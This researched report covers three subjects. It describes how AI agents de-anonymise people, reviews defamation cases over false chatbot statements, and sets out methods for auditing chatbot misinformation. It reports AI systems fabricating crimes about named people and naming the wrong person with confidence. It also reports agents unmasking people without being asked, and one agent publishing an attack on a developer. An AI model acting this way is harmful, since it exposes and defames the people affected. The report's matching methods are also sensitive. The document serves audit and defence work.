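| 5–9 | 1,118 | 23.2% |
| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |

Overall recall was only 8.5%, because nearly half of the users had only one film in common. This average hides the people most at risk, so a tester should report results by length of history. No single film opinion in this test was revealing, so someone who checks each post before publishing it could still become identifiable.

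Starting a new account may not protect someone either. Lermen and colleagues tried to match 5,000 users' earlier comments to their later ones among 10,000 candidates. Their full system found about a third of the matches at 99% precision.

### Precision when most accounts have no match

In all of these matching results, everyone the system looked for was among the candidates. A real attacker seldom knows whether the target is among them. For example, an employer might compare an anonymous critic's posts with its staff list when the critic is a customer, in which case every name on the list would be wrong.

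Lermen and colleagues give a formula for precision that takes this into account. It uses π, the share of accounts that are matchable, meaning that their owner is among the candidates, and three rates:

- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of matchable accounts for which the system names the right person. This is the same as recall.
- FMR, the false match rate, is the share of matchable accounts for which it names the wrong person.
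- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of unmatchable accounts for which it names anyone at all.

Precision = (π × TPR) / (π × TPR + π × FMR + (1 − π) × FPIR)

Suppose the three rates are 0.45, 0.02 and 0.001, which are invented figures for a fairly good system. The table applies them to one million accounts.

| | Half are matchable | One in 1,000 is matchable |
|---|---|---|
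| Matchable accounts | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| Unmatchable accounts | 500,000 | 999,000 |
| Right person named | 225,000 | 450 |
| Wrong person named, matchable account | 10,000 | 20 |
| Someone named, unmatchable account | 500 | 999 |
| Precision | 225,000 / 235,500 = 96% | 450 / 1,469 = 31% |

The system performs equally well in both columns, but when matches are rare, more than two-thirds of the people it names are wrongly identified. Nearly all of these errors come from unmatchable accounts, so a test that contains only matchable accounts cannot detect them, however large the test is.

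The cost argument is also weaker when few accounts can be matched. At $1 per account, each correct identification costs about $4 if half the accounts can be matched, but more than $2,200 if only one in 1,000 can. An attacker with a limited budget would first narrow the pool, for instance to accounts that mention a particular company.

Lermen and colleagues estimate that their method could still achieve 9% recall at 90% precision if only one account in 10,000 were matchable. By their formula, this requires no more than about one false alarm per million unmatchable accounts. They tested 5,000 such accounts, and a single false alarm among them would have been a rate 200 times too high, so the estimate depends on their having seen none. That result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.06%, which would put precision below 2%. The estimate may be correct, but confirming it would take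 a test with millions of unmatchable accounts.

### The Anthropic interviews

The best-known attempts to identify people whose names really had been withheld used 1,250 interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025. An AI interviewer had asked professionals, including 125 scientists, how they used AI at work. Anthropic had redacted some details, and the script for the general workforce included the assurance that what participants shared "won't be personally attributed to you".

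Li found that 24 of the scientists had discussed published work, and an agent with web search matched six of them to publications. Some of these were single-author theses, which identified the interviewee, while a paper with several authors only narrowed the choice. Lermen and colleagues then tried 33 of the scientists and judged that their agent had identified nine. They rejected two other matches because the transcripts contradicted them.

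Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and repeated it up to four times for each person named. They accepted a name only if it came up in at least three runs. Their direct search had produced a person's name for 72 transcripts, and 42 of these met that standard. A less direct method added one more, for a total of 43 people, or 3.4% of the interviews. Repeating the search filters out unstable guesses, but a model can make the same mistake every time. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm the 43 identifications, and Wen and Li have not published the names.

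Exposure could hurt these people even though the interviews were only about their work. According to Li, some had admitted doubting their own skills, criticised colleagues, or described uses of AI that might break an employer's or a journal's rules. Li contacted Anthropic within a day of the release and asked it to withdraw the interviews and seek consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to have their raw transcripts published and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". It clarified the dataset's description but had taken no further action by January 8, 2026.

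Participants agreed to publication, but the script's reassurance could easily have led them to think they would stay anonymous. An organisation that plans to release interviews or survey comments should run an identification test first, because it cannot recall copies afterwards. Even a passed test cannot rule out later identification. Li points out that a scientist who is unidentifiable today may become identifiable when the paper they described is published.

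### What a wrong identification does

A person wrongly linked to an account can be blamed for everything posted on it. If a nurse writes anonymously about dangerous mistakes at a hospital, and a model attributes the account to a colleague who trained at the same university, the colleague may lose their job over posts they have never seen. The evidence will look convincing because most of it is true of both people. The colleague would struggle to prove that the account isn't theirs, and the nurse could clear them only by coming forward.

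Models often name somebody when they should abstain. Wen and Li looked at cases where the right name appeared in the search results but the model gave a different final answer. In 82% of these cases, the model named someone else.

A model's stated confidence helps identify which answers are correct, but the same label can mean different things in different models. For the six strongest systems in the same study, keeping only the answers marked "high" or "very high" raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, "very high" answers were right 97% of the time, but "high" answers only 44% of the time. An investigator who trusted Gemini's "high" answers because another model's had been reliable would accuse the wrong person more often than not.

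Mostly accurate reports can also contain errors. Paleka and colleagues had their agent write dossiers on about 140 volunteers, 89 of whom reviewed the results. Antipov reports that they rated the accuracy at 8.2 out of 10 on average, yet almost 97% found at least one mistake. In a closer check of 20 people's dossiers, about 3% of the statements were false. Assessors judged 13% of the false statements capable of serious harm. The agent mistook a family cat's Facebook page for that of a volunteer's sister. According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能开盒所有人* (2026), a Chinese press account, it also wrongly accused someone of exaggerating their achievements, which that person said could end a career.

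The volunteers could spot these mistakes because they knew their own lives. An employer or stalker reading a dossier, which averages 12,800 words, lacks that knowledge. Anyone who receives such a match should treat it as a lead and look for evidence that does not depend on the same shared traits.

A test report should count wrong names separately from abstentions. A system that correctly identifies 60 people out of 100 and abstains on the rest has the same recall as one that correctly identifies 60 and gives the wrong name for the other 40.

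### How far the results carry over

Lermen and colleagues accept that their recall figures may be too high for two reasons. People who link their forum account to their LinkedIn page probably take less care elsewhere too, which makes them easier to identify than someone who is hiding. The two halves of a divided Reddit history are also more alike than a person's main account and a secret one. The researchers still argue that the rate of wrong guesses should be similar for ordinary profiles, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to make more mistakes on them.

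Wen and Li's results cast doubt on this. They had a model write 822 interviews based on public facts about real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, so they knew the right name for each. The names that models gave with high confidence were correct 90% of the time for professors but only 48% for actors. A professor's institution, field and publications together identify one person, whereas many actors share the same credits. A precision figure measured on technology workers may not hold for nurses or teenagers. Wen and Li's figures also do not represent the general population, since everyone in their test had a public web presence.

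Estimates for larger pools are rough. In the LinkedIn test, recall at 90% precision fell from 68% with 1,000 candidates to 55% with 89,000. If it kept falling by the same amount with each tenfold increase, it would be about 45% with a million. For the Reddit histories divided by date, Lermen and colleagues project 35% with a million candidates, based on tests with at most 10,000. They say this projection needs large margins of error, and the trend may not continue.

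The models may also have remembered some of these people from their training data. Lermen and colleagues reply that more reasoning improved the results, which memory alone would not explain, and that LinkedIn pages were probably not in the training data. The first point is weak, because extra reasoning could also help a model recall someone. Wen and Li tested memory directly by switching off web search, and three open models still identified between 15% and 28% of the interviewees. With search on, one of the three, Kimi K3, often put the right name in its queries before any result had mentioned it. When Wen and Li reran those cases without search, it still named the right person in 81% of them.

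Lermen and colleagues add that whether the model relied on memory makes little difference to the victim, who is exposed either way. This is true of people whose writing is in the training data, but memory will not help a model identify someone who has published almost nothing. A tester measuring the risk to such people should therefore run the test with and without search, and report results for well-known and obscure people separately.

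Since February 2026, later studies have supported the general finding on different data, but outsiders cannot rerun the original tests because Lermen and colleagues withheld their code and profiles to prevent misuse. The December study by Paleka and colleagues is not fully independent, because three of its four authors also worked on the original study. Ko and colleagues, who did not work on the original, gave an agent 40 search histories released by the internet company AOL in 2006 and confirmed the identities of ten people. They had selected the 40 from about 1.6 million histories for their local and professional detail, so the proportion identified is not an estimate of the general risk.

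Ko and colleagues also found that agents can identify people without being asked to. They gave agents ordinary analytical tasks on pairs of invented datasets, one anonymised and one with names. Claude 4.5 identified the right person in 16 of 20 cases. An employee who asks an agent to compare an anonymous staff survey with a personnel file could be given a colleague's name without asking for it, so organisations should test routine requests as well as explicit attempts to unmask someone.

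## False statements about named people

A wrong match attributes one person's posts to someone else. A model can also generate accusations about acts that nobody committed, as ChatGPT did when it described Holmen as a murderer. An agent can publish such material itself, and one has posted an attack on a software developer.

### Why models guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered July 3, June 15 and January 1. All three were wrong, as his birthday is in autumn. Three popular chatbots each gave a different wrong title for his dissertation.

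A model can learn to spell from patterns that recur across millions of texts, but it cannot work out one person's birthday from other people's, because birthdays follow no pattern. Only one of 365 possible dates is right for each person. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong because it appears in so many documents, but an ordinary person's may appear only once, in an obituary.

Kalai and colleagues prove that a language model's error rate when writing statements is at least about twice its error rate when sorting true statements from false ones. The sorting task uses equal numbers of true and false statements and classifies them by the probability the model assigns to each. For birthdays the model has never seen, sorting is no better than chance, so any date it states will nearly always be wrong.

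To estimate how many such gaps a model has, they use the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer. The idea goes back to Alan Turing. If many of the things in a sample have turned up only once, there are probably many more that have not turned up at all. When 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model (one that developers have not yet trained to give useful replies) should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The full bound for birthdays, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

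error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

N is the number of training examples, and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the training text. If δ is zero and N is 100 million, a singleton rate of 20% implies an error rate of at least 18%. With only a million examples, that minimum drops to 8%, so the simple rule works only with a lot of data.

The bound does not make fabrication inevitable. A model that says "I don't know" whenever it lacks the answer makes no errors, but its probabilities differ from those of the training text, so δ is large and the bound no longer applies. Developers could teach a model to abstain in this way after the initial training. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual scoring discourages developers from doing so, because most tests award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Even guessing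 a birthday, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores better on average than saying "I don't know". Of ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and the tenth gave partial credit.

They propose stating the penalty for wrong answers in the question itself. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above t. At t = 0.9, the penalty is nine points, and a random guess at a birthday loses almost nine points on average.

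This theory fits birthdays better than biographies because it assumes that every possible answer is equally likely beforehand, whereas a model can partly predict someone's occupation from other facts about them. *Innovation* (2026) describes a looser assumption in earlier work, which allows some unseen statements to be more likely to be true than others, by up to a fixed factor. Neither version explains why ChatGPT invented a murder conviction for Holmen instead of a harmless career.

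### Mixing people up and misreading pages

A model may also attach correct facts to the wrong person or company. This happened to the German publisher Verlagshaus24 and its subsidiary GeraMond. *Google found responsible for AI generated search results* reports that when users searched for either name with the word "scam", Google's AI Overview answered that the company was known for dubious business practices. The overview had confused them with other companies that were under suspicion.

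Language models can confuse people who appear in the same story, as well as people who share a name. In *Black Bird*, the television series based on Keene's life, Keene goes to prison to befriend a suspected serial killer. Google's AI Overviews allegedly described Keene as serving life for the murders of three women. Most likely, the system found both men in the same articles and swapped their roles. Court reporters, victims and witnesses face the same risk, because their names appear beside descriptions of crimes.

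Retrieval does not prevent these errors, because the model can misread the page it fetches. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, alleges that an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued it. Libertarian Guide's *Large Libel Models* reports that the overview linked to several pages but that, according to the complaint, none of them mentioned such a suit. JetStream Security summarises a Times study of AI Overviews in which the share of accurate answers not fully supported by the pages they cited rose from 37% to 56% with Gemini 3. A tester therefore has to open every cited page.

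### A test for false claims about people

An organisation that offers a chatbot, or uses one to research people, can test how often the chatbot makes false accusations by asking it about three groups of people. The first group is well-known people, about whom the chatbot has plenty of data. The second is little-known people, about whom it should often decline to answer. The third is people who share a name with someone else, preferably someone with a criminal record or a scandal. Volunteers are best for the last two groups because they can confirm what is true and have agreed to the risk. A few invented names are a useful control because any detailed biography of a nonexistent person is fabricated.

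The tester asks the model a neutral question about each person, such as who they are, and a leading question that presupposes wrongdoing, such as what they were accused of. Ordinary users ask both kinds. In the German case, Google's autocomplete had suggested the word "scam". The tester should report results for the two kinds separately, because a company can more easily blame the user for a false answer to a leading question.

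A chatbot's answers to the same question vary, so the tester needs to ask each question many times, each time in a new conversation with memory off. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone in 2% of its answers, ten runs have an 18% chance of revealing it, and a hundred have an 87% chance. The tester should save each full answer with the date, the model version, the search setting and copies of the cited pages.

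Scorers then judge each claim on three points:

- A claim is false if reliable records or the person concerned can show that it is wrong.
- It is harmful if people who believed it would think worse of the person or treat them worse.
- It is unsupported if no page cited in the answer backs it up, even if it happens to be true.

Scoring claims instead of whole answers matters when a sentence is partly true. According to Bot Mutiny, an AI Overview called Keene a "successful drug/gun dealer", and he objects that he never sold guns. A single score for that sentence would not show which part he disputes. A second model can score the claims first, but Kalai and colleagues warn that such graders sometimes mark confident bluffs as correct, so a person should check every accusation.

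The invented results below cover 20 people in each group. The tester asked each question ten times per person, so each row represents 200 answers. One answer can count in several columns.

| Group and question | Abstained | Contained a false claim | Contained a false and harmful claim | Contained an unsupported claim | People falsely accused or otherwise harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known, neutral | 0 | 10 (5%) | 0 | 30 (15%) | 0 of 20 |
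| Well-known, leading | 4 (2%) | 16 (8%) | 4 (2%) | 36 (18%) | 2 of 20 |
| Little-known, neutral | 120 (60%) | 40 (20%) | 2 (1%) | 56 (28%) | 2 of 20 |
| Little-known, leading | 110 (55%) | 56 (28%) | 24 (12%) | 70 (35%) | 9 of 20 |
| Shared name, neutral | 40 (20%) | 70 (35%) | 30 (15%) | 50 (25%) | 5 of 20 |
| Shared name, leading | 30 (15%) | 90 (45%) | 60 (30%) | 64 (32%) | 8 of 20 |

Of the 1,200 answers, 10% contained a harmful falsehood, but the rate ranged from zero to 30% depending on the person and the question. Abstentions can also make the rate look low. In the neutral runs about little-known people, the chatbot abstained 60% of the time and gave a false answer 20% of the time, so half of the answers it did give were false.

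The last column helps identify the cause of the errors. In the neutral runs for shared names, the 30 harmful answers concerned only five people, an average of six per person in ten runs. A falsehood that recurs suggests a mix-up or a bad source, while one that changes from run to run, like Kalai's birthday, suggests guessing. The sample of twenty people is small, so even the zero in the first row is consistent with harm to as many as 14% of well-known people.

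### The cases so far

In Reason's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh counts nine such suits filed by people and companies in US courts by mid-2026.

OpenAI won the first AI defamation suit to reach judgment. Mark Walters, an American radio host, alleged that ChatGPT had told the journalist Fred Riehl that a lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling from the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. Walters was not a party to that lawsuit. *Judge Denies Motion to Dismiss AI Defamation Suit* (Brown and Hummel, 2024) reports that Judge Tracie Cason of Georgia refused to dismiss his claim in January 2024. After the two sides exchanged evidence, she ruled for OpenAI on May 19, 2025. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* identifies three independent grounds for her decision: a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown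 fault, and he could not recover damages.

In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, the Delaware judge, Adams (2026), listed 22 statements about Starbuck that Google's AI allegedly produced between August 14 and October 17, 2025. They included accusations of rape, a conviction for assault and a shooting. Google did not contend that any of them was true. On July 24, 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the suit, so it can move to discovery, in which each side must hand over evidence. She has not found that Google defamed Starbuck, because at this stage she had to accept his factual allegations and ask only whether he could possibly win. She also took no position on whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google had assumed for the purposes of its motion that it can. In the opinion, the 2023 answers from Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, are only background, although Claims Journal presents the case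 as one about Bard.

Keene's suit is in federal court in Illinois, where Judge Thomas Durkin let part of it proceed in September 2026. On October 14, Keene filed an amended complaint that adds AI Overviews dated between June and September 2026, including one that calls him a "former drug-dealing kingpin". The next day, Bot Mutiny, a small news site, found no response from Google on the docket. Keene seeks at least $2.5 million on the complaint's first page and what appears to be $250 million later in the document.

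Wolf River Electric sued Google in a Minnesota state court in March 2025 and is seeking more than $100 million, according to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*. Google moved the case to federal court, but a judge there sent it back in January 2026 because Google had acted too late. The judge did not decide whether the overview was defamatory.

PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation* reports that the two publishers obtained a preliminary injunction from a German regional court on May 28, 2026. The injunction forbids Google from repeating specific false claims. Google planned to appeal. UK Human Rights Blog's *AI liability in defamation Part 1* (2025) reports that no UK court had ruled on AI defamation by November 2025.

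noyb filed Holmen's case as a complaint to the Norwegian data protection authority, not as a defamation suit. It asked the authority to order OpenAI to delete the false output and adjust its model, and to fine the company. There appears to be no published decision yet.

### What the cases turn on

Walters lost partly because of who had read the false answer. In *Defamation and AI*, the lawyers Quinn and Schwartz note that Riehl may already have had a copy of the lawsuit that ChatGPT was supposed to summarise, and that ChatGPT had warned him of its limitations. Riehl never published the claim. Schwartz doubts that the ruling would survive an appeal. In Starbuck's Delaware case, Google argued that he had not said who received the statements. Adams replied that Delaware law does not require proof that a reader believed them, and that Starbuck had described at least two people who asked him about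 accusations they had seen.

Starbuck's weakest evidence on this point is an alleged response from Google's AI, according to which it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he was asking the court to trust a system that he accused of constant lying. Before discovery, Adams would not rule out that the figure was right. But a chatbot does not normally have access to other people's conversations, so the number is probably another fabrication. Google's logs would be far better evidence.

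Fault is harder for well-known plaintiffs to prove. In the US, a private person may need to show only negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication had this state of mind. Walters argued that OpenAI knew ChatGPT could fabricate, but Cason found no evidence that anyone there could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. She also rejected an argument that would have made the company liable without fault, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025).

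A warning can give the company the knowledge it would otherwise lack. Starbuck complained publicly in 2023 and 2024, and Google's legal department received two letters from him before the first of the 22 statements. Volokh (Reason, 2025) suggests that continuing to publish after such notice might be enough to show actual malice. Keene alleges that Google apologised privately in 2025 for an "unknown error" but was still publishing false claims about him more than a year later. Anyone handling a complaint should therefore record when it arrived and exactly which statements it covers.

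Notice may still not be enough if the model keeps producing different falsehoods. Volokh's argument, in Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI*, applies to software that regularly repeats specific false statements after a warning. Adams had not seen Starbuck's letters and did not know which statements they named. A company could plausibly argue that a letter about an invented assault did not warn it of an invented shooting. The counterargument is that repeated, varied accusations against one person are evidence of a defect that the company could address, for example by having the system decline to answer questions about whether that person has committed crimes. Volokh also argues that private individuals who can prove damage should be able to sue over negligent design.

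Companies rely heavily on disclaimers. In a January 2026 brief in the Keene case, Google argued that ordinary users would not take AI Overviews as fact because of the accompanying warnings (Mealey's, *Google*, 2026). Disclaimers helped OpenAI against Walters, but by then the evidence had shown which warnings Riehl received. Durkin found that the parties disputed whether a disclaimer had appeared, and Adams declined to consider Google's disclaimers without evidence of who had seen them. The Munich court rejected the argument that users can check for themselves.

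Simon's survey also weakens this defence, since most people who used AI for factual questions trusted the answers. Readers cannot tell from a general warning about mistakes which statements are false.

Google also argued in Munich that it did not own the content of the overview. A search engine has some protection when it only links to other people's pages. The court found that an overview does more than list links, and called it "above all an expression of Google's business activities", in the translation quoted in Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026). In US law, Section 230 similarly shields online services from liability for content that others provide. Volokh and Bambauer argue in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 does not cover text that a company's own AI generates.

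Another defence is that the user provoked the answer. Feiner reports in *Google is fighting the defamation battle Meta caved on* that Google claims Starbuck misused developer tools. This defence could succeed if the false statements appeared only after unusual prompting, but it would not explain an accusation that appears when a stranger types in a name. A test therefore needs neutral questions.

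Wolf River's main advantage over Starbuck is proof of damage. It alleges that customers cancelled contracts because of the overview, and Reason (2026) considers its case much stronger because it has provable economic losses. Starbuck relies on distress and fear of attack. Google argued that the law of Tennessee, where Starbuck lives, requires proof of damage. Adams agreed that Tennessee law does not presume damage but held that emotional distress can be enough, so Starbuck's claim could proceed under either state's law.

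### Accuracy, correction and erasure under the GDPR

A person can request a correction under the GDPR without having to prove that anyone believed the false statement or that the organisation was at fault. Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and obliges the organisation responsible to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people a right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, and Article 17 gives them a right to erasure on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing, with exceptions that include freedom of expression. The organisation normally has one month to respond to a request.

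These duties are easy to apply to a database, where a clerk can find Holmen's entry and change it, but a trained model has no such entry. A false answer comes from millions of numbers that also produce unrelated answers, so changing them to correct an answer about one person can affect what the model generates about others. The falsehood may not exist until someone asks the question, and it may be different the next time.

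Erasing data about a person can also make false statements about them more likely. If a developer removes the few documents that mention a little-known person and retrains the model, the new model won't learn the true facts in those documents. By Kalai and colleagues' reasoning, it will then tend to guess unless it has learned to abstain. Blocking all answers about a name prevents such guesses, but it also suppresses accurate information about everyone else with that name.

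European regulators have disagreed about whether the model itself contains personal data. In a 2024 discussion paper, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that it does not, and that people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs. In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the national authorities, said that regulators must decide case by case, and that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of extracting that data, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. This test fits Holmen's case awkwardly because nobody could extract a murder conviction that was never in the training data, although his home town and the number of his children might be extractable.

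OpenAI responded in practice by adding web search, which corrects the output but not necessarily the model. noyb argues that a warning about possible mistakes does not satisfy the duty of accuracy. An organisation that uses someone else's model can usually correct only the output, and it can check the correction only by asking the model again. If a false accusation used to appear in 2% of answers, the organisation needs 149 answers in a row without it to be 95% confident that the rate has fallen.

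## Auditing chatbot answers for false information about the world

A false answer about a war or an election can mislead far more people than one about Holmen. Simon reports that 9% of people in six countries use AI for news, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 2% of US adults said they often got news from chatbots and 7% said they sometimes did. Elections may lead others to consult chatbots. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) estimates that up to 13% of eligible UK voters used a chatbot to research their choice in 2024.

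These people are not necessarily worse informed. In an experiment in the same paper, participants who researched political issues with a chatbot gained as much knowledge as those who used a search engine. Chatbots tend to look worse in audits, partly because auditors often ask about falsehoods that are already circulating.

### How web search leads to false answers

Web search gives a model pages to work from, so it has less need to guess, but the pages may be wrong or the model may misuse them.

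Chatbots sometimes cite weak sources. In September 2026 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, published an audit of seven chatbots' answers about US elections. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site made to look like a local newspaper. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. An answer that cites a partisan site can still be true, but a voter who sees what looks like a local paper has little reason to check.

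Limiting chatbots to a list of approved sites would not prevent every error, because reputable sources can be wrong too. In June 2025 the *Telegraph* and the Australian site News.com.au carried a false claim that China had sent a military cargo plane to Iran, and chatbots repeated it, according to NewsGuard.

On some topics, nearly all the pages a search can find are false. *Chinese State-Sponsored Content Dominates the Mandarin Media Ecosystem* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a NewsGuard test of 11 chatbots on ten false claims spread by Chinese state media or pro-China accounts. The chatbots gave false information in 35% of answers about Taiwan and 20% of answers about the West, probably because few international outlets cover local news in Taiwan. The language of the question can also change the answer. When asked in English whether millions of Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach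 their president, Mistral's chatbot said there was no credible evidence, but when asked in Mandarin, it said yes and cited Xinhua, China's state news agency.

A government or company can also plant pages for search tools and models to find. Microsoft's Copilot cited AmigoNews.net when asked how many people had signed the same petition. According to Lin and Blachez, the French agency Viginum had found that Chinese state media employees ran this site and 12 other fake news sites.

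Facts also go out of date. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC had journalists at 22 public broadcasters check answers from four AI assistants. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, not counting problems with sources. For answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup, the share was 9%. A death toll can rise for weeks, so a chatbot may retrieve a news report whose figure is already out of date.

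Chatbots also attribute claims to the wrong source. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini credited Radio France but linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information. The Radio France segment it quoted was satire. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that Meta AI credited the magazine *Le Point* with a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France. *Le Point* never published the story, which came from a video impersonating the magazine.

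Finally, a chatbot may accept a false premise in the question. After Russia shelled a historic Ukrainian monastery in June 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed it. All six corrected the premise. Chatbots have done worse in other tests. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) reports that six chatbots were much less accurate on current news when the question itself was flawed.

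### The Pravda network

The best-known case of planting is the Pravda network, a group of websites that publish pro-Kremlin stories in bulk. According to Daily Declaration (2025), the American Sunlight Project studied a sample of the sites and estimated that the network publishes over 3.6 million articles a year. The true number is probably higher, because the sample left out some of the most active sites. NewsGuard has identified 207 false claims that the network promoted.

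Planted pages can influence an answer through the training data or through web search. Pages in the training data have no effect until the developer releases a new version of the model, but a chatbot can retrieve a planted page as soon as a search engine lists it. An auditor can get some idea of which route the page took by asking the same question with search on and off.

Researchers disagree about how much the network affects answers. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) states that the network was designed to infect AI models. In that month's audit, ten chatbots repeated the network's claims or failed to respond 24% of the time. But NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) gives failure rates of 40% for June and 25% for July, when the auditors used other sets of false claims. The comparison is rough because the claims change with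 each audit, but it gives no sign that the network's claims were harder for chatbots to reject than other falsehoods.

When a chatbot repeats a false claim, that also does not show where it found the claim. All 15 false stories in the NPR test had spread on social media as well as on websites. NPR found that AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned sites at about the same rate as ordinary search results did, which is evidence against such sites having unusual influence on chatbots.

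Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, offers another explanation. In a working paper described by NPR, he found that AI tools are inaccurate more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. This suggests that planting many pages does the most damage on topics journalists have written little about.

NewsGuard argues in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* that later attempts to repeat its audits get different results because reliable reporting has appeared in the meantime. This fits Wack's explanation, since reliable pages are scarcest in the first days of a false story. A direct test would ask the same chatbot the same questions with and without the network's pages in its search results.

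The answer affects what defenders should do. Chatbot companies should block the sites if the problem is the number of planted pages. If it is a lack of good pages, publishing a correction quickly should help, even in one language. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert, told NPR that when conspiracy theories had been debunked only in Turkish, a chatbot found and summarised the debunking for him.

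### False health summaries

Errors in AI answers to health questions can reach people who never chose to use a chatbot. Access Now's *Artificial Insecurity* describes a *Guardian* investigation that found medical errors in the AI summaries above Google's search results, including false information about cancer and liver disease. A patient who reads that an abnormal result is normal might skip a follow-up appointment, though Access Now does not report that any patient did so. Google removed the summaries concerned but maintained that such errors are anomalies in a reliable tool.

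Removing a summary fixes the searches that journalists tried, but the same error may return when someone words the question differently. After NPR shared the failed questions from its own test with Microsoft, the company's search engine, Bing, also stopped generating summaries for them. An auditor should keep some questions private and reword others before testing again, so that a company can't pass the second test by suppressing a handful of answers.

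Auditors should also word their questions the way patients would. Access Now cites University of Oxford research in which chatbots could identify a condition in a medical exam scenario but mostly failed to identify the same condition from real-world symptoms.

### Choosing claims and writing questions

An audit begins with a list of claims, each paired with a correct answer and dated evidence. The auditor should write these answers before seeing any of the chatbot's output, because a fluent reply can make a doubtful claim seem reasonable.

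The meaning of an audit's result depends largely on where the tested claims come from. The EBU and BBC used 30 questions that audiences had actually asked. The Open Data Institute generated more than 22,000 questions about British public services, such as how to apply for the benefit Universal Credit, and compared the answers with the government's website. NewsGuard samples from its catalogue of false claims. Audience questions suit an organisation that wants to know how often its users get a wrong answer. If it wants to know how the system responds when prompted with false claims, a catalogue like NewsGuard's is more suitable.

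If a list contains only false claims, a chatbot that denies everything will get a perfect score. The auditor should therefore add true claims that sound surprising and count how often the chatbot wrongly rejects them.

Old claims make the test easier, because the chatbot may find the same fact checks the auditor uses to grade its answers. For a study described in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, researchers took all their claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, which was also the source the chatbots cited most. Such a test is useful for measuring whether a chatbot can find a published fact check, but it is a poor guide to how well the chatbot handles breaking news.

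For each false claim, the auditor writes a neutral question and a leading question, as in a test for false accusations. The auditor also writes a hostile request, which asks the chatbot to produce the falsehood for others to read.

Critics have objected that NewsGuard's leading and hostile questions are designed to provoke falsehoods. NewsGuard replies that some users do have false assumptions and some do want to produce propaganda, and calls this "a feature, not a bug". Both uses are real, but the report should give separate rates for neutral, leading and hostile questions, because an average over the three is hard to interpret. A false answer to a neutral question misleads someone who wanted the truth, while a successful hostile request shows that the chatbot can help a propagandist, who already knows the claim is false.

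### Running the test

Besides the date, version and search setting, the auditor records the subscription level, language and country, which can all change the answers. A model may behave differently through a programming interface than in the consumer app of the same name.

Search settings alone can greatly affect how often a chatbot repeats false information. Euronews (2025) reports that the newspaper *Les Echos* found that Mistral's chatbot repeated false information about France and its president 58% of the time in English and 31% in French. Mistral said the issues were related to which of its assistants were connected to web search.

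Published audits do not always make clear which model versions were tested. Lin and Blachez list ChatGPT-5.5 alongside Gemini 2.0 and Grok-2, two models that were long out of date by July 2026. A reader cannot tell whether the testers used old models or recorded the wrong names.

Auditors should test all the systems within a day or two of one another, because a correction published partway through would favour those tested last. As in a test for false accusations, they also need to repeat the runs and save copies of the cited pages.

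### Scoring the answers

Before scoring, someone shuffles the answers and removes the chatbots' names, so that a scorer who distrusts a company cannot mark down its chatbot's answers for that reason. Two people score each answer independently, and a third settles disagreements.

The report should state how often the two scorers agreed, adjusted for the agreement that chance would produce. Cohen's kappa is the usual measure:

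κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose each scorer marks 20% of answers as false and they agree on 84% of them. Scorers who marked answers at random in those proportions would agree on 0.2² + 0.8² = 68%, so κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5. This is only moderate agreement, which suggests that the scoring rules need revision.

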